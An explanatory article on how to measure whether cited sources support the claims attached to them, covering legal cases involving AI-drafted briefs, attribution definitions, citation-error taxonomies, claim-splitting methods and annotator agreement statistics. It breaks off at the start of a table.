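# Measuring whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it

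## What it means for a source to support a claim

A source supports a claim if, read in context, it states or implies the same thing. A claim here is a statement that someone can check against a source. To measure support, a judge (a person or a program) compares a claim with one source cited for it. This claim-citation pair is the usual unit of measurement, whether the text is a medical article, a court brief or an answer from a chatbot. Judging support goes beyond an existence check, which establishes only that the cited document exists and that its bibliographic details or link are correct.

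*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case about the advance payment of legal fees, illustrates the gap between the two checks. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief in which the defendants found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up legal propositions. The plaintiffs' counsel acknowledged revising the text with a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. A day later counsel wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

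Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) disagreed in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. In her July 1 order, she found that counsel had removed the quotation marks around erroneous statements of law but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision, for the principle that Delaware courts recognize that fiduciaries nearly always have financial interests in line with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. Removing the quotation marks means counsel no longer claims to be quoting the court, but the decision must still contain the reasoning attributed to it.

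Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court issued its sanctions opinion on November 13, 2026, and that the lawyer who signed the brief had left citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. According to the Bureau of AI's incident register entry, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, the lawyer had to pay that sum to the court and his firm received no penalty.

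The original brief contained both fabricated citations, which point to sources that do not exist, and unsupported citations, which point to real sources that do not support the claims attached to them. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, makes the same distinction for legal writing, calling the two errors "fabrication" and "misrepresentation", and considers misrepresentation much harder to detect. A database lookup exposes most invented cases but not a false account of a real one, because the case name, volume and page number are all genuine.

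Verma describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision, with the correct volume and court. The filing quoted two sentences on a lawyer's duty to monitor compliance that do not appear in the opinion, though their general sense resembles principles discussed in the *Zubulake* series of decisions. A careful paraphrase might therefore have passed a support check that the quotation fails. Because a quotation also makes a claim about exact wording, whoever checks the citation has to test the wording separately from the gist.

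The distinction matters most for grounded generation, in which a language model writes text from documents supplied or retrieved for it, usually with citations. Because the documents come from a search or from the user, the system is less likely to invent one. Verma credits retrieval, database lookups and self-correction by AI agents with making fabricated legal citations less frequent. A sentence can still misreport the document it cites, even when that document is real.

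### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this loose idea of support into a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources. Its central test, which people can understand without training, is whether a reader would agree with the sentence made by putting "according to the source" in front of the claim.

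In their running example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age at the time, but a reader can still accept "according to this paragraph, George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out", because his age follows from the two dates. The definition allows for arithmetic and for reasoning that combines several passages.

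Most sentences cannot be tested as written because their meaning depends on context. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old Harrison was when the album came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". On its own, that answer does not identify the person or the date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore evaluate what linguists call the explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the sentence's meaning in context but can be understood without that context. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old at the release of *Wonderwall Music*". "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not enough, because he was 25 for only one year and the sentence does not specify when.

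Formally, take a sentence *s* in a context *c*, where *c* consists of the preceding conversation and a time *t*. Write *E(c, s)* for the explicature. The sentence is attributable to identified sources if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some body of material, such as paragraphs from a set of web pages.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in the context *c*.
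3. *E(c, s)* is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*", reading *E(c, s)* relative to the time *t*.

The last condition includes a time because whether a source supports a sentence can depend on when someone says it. The Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's death as 29 November 2001, so it supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if someone says this in December 2021, but not in 2010. The third condition excludes questions: "Have you heard that album?" has a clear meaning in context but asserts nothing for a source to support.

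Annotators should judge whether a text is interpretable before they judge whether a source supports it, because the order affects the verdict. Rashkin and colleagues showed annotators the generated text and any preceding conversation, and revealed the source only if the annotator could understand all of the text. They had found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict. Readers are used to cooperating with a speaker, so when they can see the source, they tend to fill in a vague sentence with what the source suggests. If a chatbot replies "the band was The Beatles" and nobody has mentioned a band, the annotator should stop there, because there is no definite claim to check yet.

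Once the claim is clear, annotators accept it only if the source supports all of the information in it. They reject it for misleading wording, missing important context or slight changes of detail. This is a sensible rule for catching distortion, since a sentence can combine accurate fragments to give a false impression. But as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge, a yes-or-no verdict on a whole passage does not distinguish one wrong word from a complete invention.

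### Entailment and degrees of support

Research on language processing uses a more general term, entailment, for the relation that the "according to" test identifies. One text entails another if an ordinary reader of the first would conclude that the second is true, even without formal proof. Entailment runs in one direction. For example, "30% of participants reported side effects" entails that some participants did, but "some participants reported side effects" does not entail the 30% figure. A citation is appropriate when the source entails the claim, so a writer may always report less precisely than the source, but not more precisely.

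A source gives full support to a claim if it entails every part of it, partial support if it entails only some parts, and no support if it entails none. A source that gives no support may contradict the claim or may not address it. Fact-checking datasets often separate these cases with the labels "supported", "refuted" and "no evidence". Both are failures for a reader deciding whether to trust the citation, but an editor would fix them differently, correcting the claim if the source contradicts it and looking for another source if it doesn't address the claim.

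How much a source may leave implicit is the least settled part of the definition. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, yet they also accept the arithmetic that yields Harrison's age. In a harder case they offer, a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim puts the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions, although the source specifies the edition only for the first. The "generic hearer" of the definition is an idealization, and real annotators differ in what background knowledge they have.

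A similar borderline case arose in actual citation checking. For *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations labeled by researchers, most of them from machine learning and language processing. In one, the source describes a custom training set for a finance "Intent Classifier", a program that sorts users' requests by what they want. The citing sentence refers to a dataset "with user questions", but the source never mentions questions. The annotators reasoned that such a program necessarily works on users' questions or intents, so they labeled the citation correct but flagged it as borderline. Of eight language models given the same pair, three also labeled it correct and five labeled it an error. Liu and colleagues conclude that their scheme would benefit from an explicit rule on implied content. Without one, some disagreements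 about whether a source supports a claim come from different definitions of "support" rather than different readings of the source.

### Four separate questions

Disputes about citations often mix up questions that have independent answers:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the source exist?
- Does the source support the claim?
- Did the writer rely on the source?

Suppose a chatbot writes from memory that George Harrison was 26 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, then searches for a citation and finds a real web page that misprints the release date as November 1969. The claim is false, because he was 25. The page still supports the claim, since Harrison was born in February 1943 and was 26 in November 1969. The chatbot did not rely on the page, because it wrote the claim before searching.

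Existence, support, truth and reliance each need different evidence. A catalogue or a working link shows that a source exists. Checking whether it supports a claim requires only the text of the source and the claim. Checking whether the claim is true requires knowledge of the world, or at least a better source, since the cited page may contain a misprint. Whether the claim actually depended on the source is a matter of how the text was written, and comparing the finished sentence with the document cannot establish that.

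Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their definition. Their test takes the source as given and leaves its quality to a separate measure that can be used alongside. This makes the work feasible, because an annotator can decide whether a paragraph supports a sentence about an album without being an authority on the Beatles. A claim with a high support score can therefore still be false if its source is wrong.

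In *Leiske v. Kidd*, counsel wrote in a letter that the cited authorities "are real" and that they "support the arguments advanced." For *Perconti*, the first assertion was accurate and the second was wrong. Even if Delaware courts have endorsed the principle about fiduciaries in other cases, so that the claim is true, *Perconti* does not support it, because a reader would not find the principle there.

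Courts also consider a source's standing, which is separate from whether it supports the claim. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances in one motion to dismiss where lawyers cited authorities that did not stand for the propositions asserted, came from inapposite jurisdictions or included inaccurate quotations. A decision from an inapposite jurisdiction may contain exactly the rule the lawyer describes. The claim and source would then pass the "according to" test, but the decision would carry little weight in that court.

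### Nine ways to misrepresent a real source

Liu and colleagues designed VeriCite to identify what is wrong with a citation, rather than only label it "unsupported." They treat a citation as two texts. The citation context is a complete sentence containing at least one reference marker, and the evidence passage is the content of the cited paper that should justify that sentence. The citation is incorrect if the passage does not support the claim in the sentence.

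Two researchers developed the categories by independently distorting 20 citation sentences and comparing the results. They then checked their draft categories against earlier lists of citation errors and of errors in machine-generated text. They also searched published papers for naturally occurring cases and found at least one for every category except "Other". The table lists the nine categories; all the examples except the one for Over-Generalization come from published papers.

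| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric Error | A key figure changes | The source gives an average of 23% for early mortality and loss to follow-up; the citing paper gives 32% |
| Opposite | A positive finding becomes negative, or the reverse | The source reports a human protein in the colons of laboratory mice; the citing paper reports none in the gut |
| Entity Error | A name, place or other specific term changes | The source names diabetic retinopathy as the leading cause of blindness in working-aged adults; the citing paper names diabetic macular oedema as a leading cause |
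| Tortured Phrase | Odd wording replaces a standard scientific term | "Device getting to know algorithms" stands in for "machine learning algorithms" |
| Over-Generalization | A specific finding becomes a broader claim | The source discusses sentiment analysis on Twitter; the citing sentence covers all online social media |
| Over-Specific | A general finding becomes too narrow | The source surveys how many focus groups researchers use; the citing paper presents three as a recommended number |
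| Partial Evidence | The source supports one part of the claim and does not settle the rest | The source covers body-mass index, heart disease and stroke; the citing sentence adds cancer |
| No Evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | The source is about moth pheromones; the citing sentence is about organic materials in electronic devices |
| Other | The error fits none of the categories above | Liu and colleagues placed 18 of their 1,453 citations here |

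The moth paper is the plainest example of a genuine article that is cited without supporting the claims attached to it. According to Liu and colleagues, thousands of unrelated studies cite it because of a fault in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles.

The Numeric Error category depends on a standard of precision that writers do not always share. In one VeriCite pair, the source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one. The citing sentence gives the difference as 300 rather than 278, and the annotators marked it as an error. Many readers would have accepted "about 300", so the annotators may have marked the sentence because "about" was missing.

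Liu and colleagues classify Numeric Error, Opposite, Entity Error and Tortured Phrase as errors that one can spot without semantic understanding, while Partial Evidence, No Evidence and the two scope errors require it. Over-Generalization and Partial Evidence are hard to tell apart. In Over-Generalization, the passage itself is enough to show that the sentence goes too far, as when the passage restricts its finding to Twitter and the sentence drops the restriction. In Partial Evidence, the sentence adds something the passage does not address, such as cancer when the study covers heart disease and stroke. But a study of Twitter does not address other platforms either, so two careful annotators could label the same sentence differently and still agree that the source does not fully support it. The eight models tested on VeriCite were also far better at telling correct citations from incorrect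 ones than at naming the category.

Tortured phrases and the Over-Specific category fit awkwardly with the definition of support. A reader who can decode a tortured phrase may still recover the intended claim. Under the scheme of Rashkin and colleagues, "device getting to know algorithms" would more likely fail at the interpretability stage, before the source is checked. Over-Specific is a problem because a general finding often does entail the narrower one. In one constructed example, the citing sentence omits variables that the source lists, including age and income. Every variable it does name may be in the source. The sentence misleads only because readers assume the list is complete. Rashkin and colleagues also count this kind of missing context against a claim.

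The focus-group example fits the "Over-Specific" category even less well, although the citation is still wrong. The cited study examined 220 papers and found that the number of focus groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. It made no recommendation, as its authors later insisted. The citing paper turned a description of what researchers do into advice about what they should do.

### Legal errors on the same list

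Most of the terms lawyers use for bad citations correspond to these categories. A misstated holding, meaning a false account of what a court decided, can fall into different categories depending on the misstatement. If a brief reports that a court granted a motion it denied, the error is Opposite. If the brief attaches the ruling to the wrong party, it is an Entity Error. *Perconti* is a case of No Evidence because the decision contains nothing on the principle.

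Will had dealt with similar citations a year before *Leiske*, in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025). A man representing himself had asked the court to compel the other side to disclose material. He cited *Terramar* for the court's broad discretion over discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence, but *Terramar* is about a motion to dismiss and does not involve discovery. He also quoted *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* against unilateral delays to discovery, but that decision concerns a request for an arrest warrant for contempt, and Will could not find the quoted sentence in any decision. Both pairs are No Evidence. When challenged, the man replied that some of the language was a paraphrase but that the principles were "directly relevant and on point". Will called that untrue and denied his motion.

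Legal citations often include a pinpoint, the page of an opinion where the supporting passage appears. In an illustration by Verma, a brief states that an opinion requires notice before a deprivation and should cite page 105, but someone changes the reference to page 112, where the court discusses remedies. The pair is No Evidence when judged against page 112 but correct when judged against the whole opinion, so the verdict depends on which passage counts as evidence. Verma holds lawyers to the cited page and gives the models under test only that page or page range. This stricter reading fits the purpose of a pinpoint, which is to spare the reader a search through the opinion.

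Errors of scope carry over most directly to legal briefs. If a brief presents a ruling about one kind of contract as a rule for all contracts, the error is Over-Generalization, as it was for the citation that presented a study of Twitter as a finding about social media at large. If the brief instead confines a general rule to a single industry, the error is Over-Specific.

The nine categories do not cover one serious fault, the omission of contrary authority. For example, a brief might cite three decisions for a rule and describe each accurately, but not mention a later decision that rejects the rule. All three pairs of sentence and cited passage are correct. The fault is in how the brief as a whole represents the law, so a judge who sees one sentence and one passage at a time cannot record it. Leaving out part of a cited decision is different. If one of the three decisions had itself limited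 the rule to emergencies and the brief left that out, the pair would fail because the limit would appear in the passage being examined.

Working with three legal analysts, Verma classifies citations by why lawyers make them. Substantive citations offer a case as the basis for a rule, procedural citations trace a case's history, and secondary citations add background, comparison or contrary authority. Lawyers introduce contrary authority with a signal such as "but see". The study tests only substantive citations, about 70% of those in its two collections, because only they assert direct support. It therefore doesn't test contrary decisions that a lawyer discloses, which are secondary citations, or those that a lawyer omits, which form no claim-citation pair.

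## Choosing the claim and the source text to compare

A sentence can make several claims, a citation at the end of a paragraph may apply to the whole paragraph or only its last clause, and the source may be hundreds of pages long. Before judging support, a checker has to split the text into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, decide which citations apply to it, fetch the sources and choose what to read in them. These choices can change the result even when the text, the sources and the judge stay the same.

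### A worked example

Take a short paragraph with two citations at the end:

> George Harrison was born in February 1943. He released his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968 and died in November 2001 (A, B).

Suppose source A is a discography that lists the album as his first solo record and gives its release date. Source B is an obituary that gives the date of his death but does not mention the album. Neither gives his date of birth, which the writer considered common knowledge and left uncited.

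A checker who works with whole sentences has two claims. One who splits them further might get four:

1. George Harrison was born in February 1943.
2. He released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968.
3. *Wonderwall Music* was his first solo album.
4. He died in November 2001.

The checker then replaces "he" and "his" with Harrison's name, because nobody can check claim 4 without knowing who died. Next, the checker decides which sentences the citations cover. If they cover only their own sentence, claim 1 has no citation and the other three claims have two each, which makes six pairs of claim and source. If they also cover the sentence before, claim 1 has the same two citations, which makes eight pairs. Finally, the checker fetches both sources, finds the album's entry in the discography and the date of death in the obituary, and judges the sources either one at a time or together.

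| Unit of text | What the citations cover | Pairs fully supported, each source alone | Claims fully supported, both sources together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Their own sentence | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Whole sentence | The preceding sentence too | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Smaller claim | Their own sentence | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Smaller claim | The preceding sentence too | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

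The same paragraph scores from 0% to 100%, although the writer cited both sources correctly. If the writer had put A after "1968" and B after "2001", the narrow rule would have produced three pairs, all supported.

### Splitting sentences into atomic facts

The usual method of splitting claims comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which proposed checking "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. In that study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Checking each fact separately shows which part of a mixed sentence is unsupported.

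Min and colleagues had three AI systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT then split the biographies into atomic facts, and human annotators revised the splits. A second group of annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The resulting score, FActScore, is the percentage of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71%. FActScore does not test a text's own citations, but researchers who do test citations have adopted its way of splitting text into facts.

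A sentence has no single correct number of facts. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, with ChatGPT usually producing more. FActScore weights every fact equally, so a sentence affects the score more if the checker splits it into more facts.

Splitting can also remove meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing method extracts the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that claim, but not the original sentence. Keeping everything in one claim avoids this problem, but then a single wrong year makes the whole claim fail. TriQua instead keeps a core statement and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, which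 it scores separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two other splitting methods. With the main model tested, its average error was 0.082, against 0.085 and 0.090.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can add claims the writer never made. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that, for one splitting method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the extracted claims. It recommends discarding the unsupported claims before checking the others against a source. Splitting can also produce claims that are true but useless. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of a program splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists".

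It is unclear whether splitting claims makes the final verdicts more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes a trade-off between the accuracy gained from splitting and the noise it introduces. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialized checking programs, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

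In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each. Splitting helped a model judge the original claims when each smaller claim came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the smaller claims were reliable. When the model received the complete evidence again after every smaller claim, splitting did not help and often made its judgments worse. This suggests that splitting a claim is of little use in citation checking unless the checker also finds the matching passage for each part.

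### Restoring context

A claim taken out of its paragraph loses the context given by the sentences around it. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured this effect in *DnDScore*, using biographies written by 12 language models. For the same biographies and the same number of facts, the average FActScore was 33% when the verifier saw bare facts such as "He was a director", and 46% when a program had first rewritten each fact to include the missing context.

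Adding too much context to a claim causes a different error. Wanner and colleagues show how "He was a director" could become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The verifier then has to check whether Tarantino directed films in the 1930s, when the original question was only whether he directed films. In the Harrison paragraph, a program might rewrite claim 4 as "George Harrison, who was born in February 1943, died in November 2001". The obituary supported the original claim but would not support this version.

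*Molecular Facts* (2024) found excess information in 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims, depending on the method. A single biography contains dozens of facts, so even this small share may affect several of them. Wanner and colleagues address this by showing the verifier both versions of a claim and asking for a verdict only on the shorter one, with the longer one as background.

### Deciding what a citation covers

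The narrowest rule is to count a citation only for the sentence it is attached to. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search tools assign credit to sources, tells its judge to ignore citations that are "merely nearby". This rule works well when writers repeat the citation after every sentence, but if a writer cites once at the end of a paragraph, the earlier sentences appear to have no source.

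*Cited but Not Verified*, an audit of AI-written research reports by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), instead uses backward assignment, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Onweller and colleagues argue that language models often use one reference for several related claims. Where they do, backward assignment finds pairs that the narrow rule misses.

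But the rule also pairs sources with sentences that the writer never meant them to support. In the Harrison paragraph, it produces two failed pairs for the date of birth, which the writer took from neither source. If a paragraph opens with the writer's own opinion and closes with a cited statistic, the rule tests the opinion against the source of the statistic. A high failure rate under backward assignment may therefore partly reflect where writers put their citations. Telling these failures apart from real misreporting would require checking a sample by hand.

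Backward assignment also fits human academic writing poorly, because authors often continue discussing a work after citing it. For *MultiCite*, Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2021) collected 12,653 passages in which computational linguistics papers discuss a cited work, and these passages could span several sentences. According to a review of the field, *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020), the usual window covers the sentence with the citation, the one before it and the two after it, which backward assignment misses.

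In *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a sentence passes if it is fully supported by the sources cited in it or within a set window of sentences before or after it. This rule errs in the writer's favor. A wider window adds more sources, including some cited for other points, so an uncited sentence can pass by luck.

A checker can also match citations to sentences by meaning instead of position. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) first discard sentences that need no citation, then ask a language model which citations belong to each remaining sentence. This could exclude the opinion in the earlier example, but it adds two model judgments before the verdict on support, and either could be wrong.

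When several citations stand together, the checker must also decide whether each has to support the claim alone. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that 14.8% of the 600 AI-written sentences it examined had more than one citation, and that about 80% of those grouped the citations at the end. For every sentence with grouped citations, human annotators applied the whole group to each fact in the sentence. If the checker then judges each source alone, two sources that each support a different part of the claim will produce failures.

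Joint judging avoids this. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, gives the judge the text of all the cited sources at once and has it grade their combined support on a three-point scale. But joint judging can hide a useless citation. If the writer added a paper on moth pheromones to the Harrison paragraph, the discography and the obituary would still support the sentence, and the joint verdict would not change. Finding the irrelevant paper requires judging each source separately.

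### Getting the source

A checker cannot always open the cited source. Onweller and colleagues record a link as failed if the page is missing, times out, sits behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors. Of these, only a missing page suggests a possible problem with the citation, and the page may still have been available when the writer cited it. A paywalled article can support a claim, so a checker who cannot open it should record the pair as unchecked rather than unsupported.

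Pages also change after they are cited. If a website corrects a figure or edits its text, a supported claim can become unsupported, or an unsupported one supported. Researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of the page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a test of a small research agent, used a fixed collection of 1,062 papers with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. But the collection had the full text of only 656 papers, and just a title, an abstract and a snippet for the rest.

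A checker who sees only a paper's abstract can confirm that the paper supports a claim, but usually cannot establish that it doesn't, because an abstract leaves out most of what the paper reports. For example, if a review cites a drug trial for a side effect that appears only in a table near the end, a checker with the abstract would call the citation unsupported, while one with the full paper would find the side effect.

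### Choosing what to read

Even when the full source is available, some programs read only a fixed number of characters from the beginning. Onweller and colleagues cut the source to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when judging whether it is on the same topic as the claim. That may be enough to recognize the topic, but the evidence for a particular claim could be anywhere in the document.

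Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that keeping only a fixed-length opening of each passage inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations "severalfold". They instead use a sliding window, in which the program checks one stretch of the passage after another and counts the citation as supported if any stretch supports the claim.

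A sliding window can still miss support for a claim when the evidence is spread across distant parts of a source. To confirm that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, a reader needs both his date of birth and the album's release date, which could be many pages apart in a full biography. A sliding window can also wrongly pass a claim if the source states a finding in one passage and withdraws it in a later one.

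A legal citation may specify which part of a source to read. As Verma's pinpoint example showed, a citation with the wrong page number can pass when checked against the whole opinion but fail when checked against the cited page, so a study of legal citations has to state which text it used.

### Experiments on citation granularity

A pinpoint is one kind of fine-grained citation, which identifies a small piece of text instead of a whole document. Many tests of AI systems require citations to single sentences, on the theory that these are easiest for people to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how this requirement affects models' citations.

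Wang and colleagues gave four open models, ranging from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions and the complete source documents. They divided the same documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited chunks by number. Because a large chunk contains more text than a single sentence, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar total amounts of text. Across all settings, the models produced 60,976 statements.

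A separate model scored the citations from 0 to 1, based on how relevant each chunk was and how well all the cited chunks together supported the statement. Scores were lowest for chunks of one or two sentences. Across 16 combinations of model and amount of text cited, the best chunk size was four to eight sentences in 12 cases and 16 to 32 in the other four. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences in total, the largest model scored 0.39 with two-sentence chunks and 0.77 with eight-sentence chunks. Answer accuracy barely changed, by -2.3% to +4.4% depending on the model.

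A citation can fail to support a correct answer because the cited text is too short. When asked about the medieval figure Alberic III, a model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named him. The sentences describing the relevant relationship were separate chunks. When all of these sentences formed one chunk, the citation supported the answer.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the scoring. A chunk counts as relevant if any of it is relevant, so a model that cites roughly the right place scores better with larger chunks. The measure of combined support does not have this bias, and it peaked below the largest available size in 15 of the 16 combinations, so larger chunks help only up to a point. The exact benefit of using chunks longer than a single sentence remains uncertain.

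Chunk size can change which model looks best. With two-sentence chunks and 16 to 31 sentences cited, the smallest model scored 0.54, while two much larger models scored 0.40 and 0.39. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than the smallest one.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation, but they annotated 200 statements themselves. They often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and with chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent their effort finding the relevant part. Splitting the source into single sentences also did not always keep citations short. Among statements citing 8 to 15 sentences in total, models given one-sentence chunks cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant.

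In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two smaller open models to answer questions from three datasets and to cite, after each claim, a document and an exact quotation from it. They scored these citations against the documents and passages marked as correct in the datasets. On biomedical questions, one model, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for choosing documents but only 6 for choosing passages. When a program matched the model's quotations to the closest text in the document, the passage score rose to 24, but the document score fell to 49.

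These scores measure overlap with a marked passage, so a model could lose points for quoting a different passage that supports the claim equally well. Still, the gap suggests that a model can often find the right document without finding the right lines. A checker who reads the whole document would accept many citations that would be rejected based on the quoted passage alone.

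## How far people agree on whether a source supports a claim

Researchers usually test automated verifiers against human labels, which are people's verdicts on whether a source supports a claim. But two people can read the same claim and passage carefully and still disagree, in which case no verifier can match both. How serious this disagreement looks depends a good deal on which statistic a study reports.

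### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two people who each accept 95% of citations at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the raw agreement and *e* the expected agreement, then

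kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Multiplying the two judges' rates of using each verdict and adding the products gives *e*. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. A variant called Fleiss' kappa covers three or more judges.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even if some skip items, and it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. On a five-point scale, for example, ratings of 4 and 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

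Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of all verdicts that are "supported". It is at most 0.5 and shrinks as one verdict comes to dominate. The reasoning is that judges who nearly always give the same verdict are probably not guessing.

None of these statistics shows whether two judges call the same pairs unsupported. Agreement on the unsupported class alone does show this. It is the number of pairs that both judges called unsupported, divided by the number that at least one did.

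The table applies all five measures to two invented sets of 100 pairs. In both sets, the judges disagree on ten pairs.

| | Few rejections | Many rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 90 | 45 |
| Both judges reject | 0 | 45 |
| Only judge A rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Only judge B rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
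| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on the unsupported class | 0 | 0.82 |

When rejections are few, each judge accepts 95 pairs and rejects 5. The judges never reject the same pair, so they agree on 90 of the 100 pairs but never agree that a pair is unsupported. Expected agreement for kappa is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. Expected agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.805 / 0.905, or about 0.89.

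Both 0.89 and −0.05 are correct, because the judges usually gave the same verdict but showed no sign of being able to tell a bad citation from a good one. Citation checking is meant to find the bad ones, so the zero is the most worrying number in the column. It is weak evidence, however, because it rests on ten rejections. The judges may be unreliable, or the set may contain no clearly bad citations.

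Verma asked three legal analysts to judge whether citations were "on point". All three judged the same ten citations from court opinions and the same ten from legal briefs. They agreed unanimously on nine of the ten from court opinions, with an AC1 of 0.88 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. They agreed unanimously on eight of the ten from briefs, with an AC1 of 0.85 but a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07.

Those figures imply that 28 of the 30 verdicts on the briefs were identical and that the other two were on different citations, so no two analysts agreed on the rarer verdict. Verma attributes the negative kappa to this imbalance between the verdicts and takes the high AC1 as a sign of genuine agreement. That is fair for the common verdict, but these ten citations cannot show whether the analysts would agree on the rarer one.

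### Agreement between people

Several other studies have had more than one person judge the same material. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad and trained them over several rounds. The annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts on chatbot answers from two datasets, on news summaries and on sentences describing tables. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then judged 50 chatbot answers and 50 summaries separately and discussed them to reach a consensus.

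Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, recruited 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. The workers judged answers from four AI search engines. Usually one worker judged each answer, but three workers judged each of 250 answers so the researchers could measure agreement. The workers rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and decided whether a statement's citations together fully supported it.

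Judging medical claims may require more specialized knowledge. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had three US-licensed doctors judge 284 pairs of medical statements and web sources for an evaluation system called SourceCheckup. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had contracted data professionals rate citations from 1 to 5. Three people rated each statement independently.

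| Study | Material judged by more than one person | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
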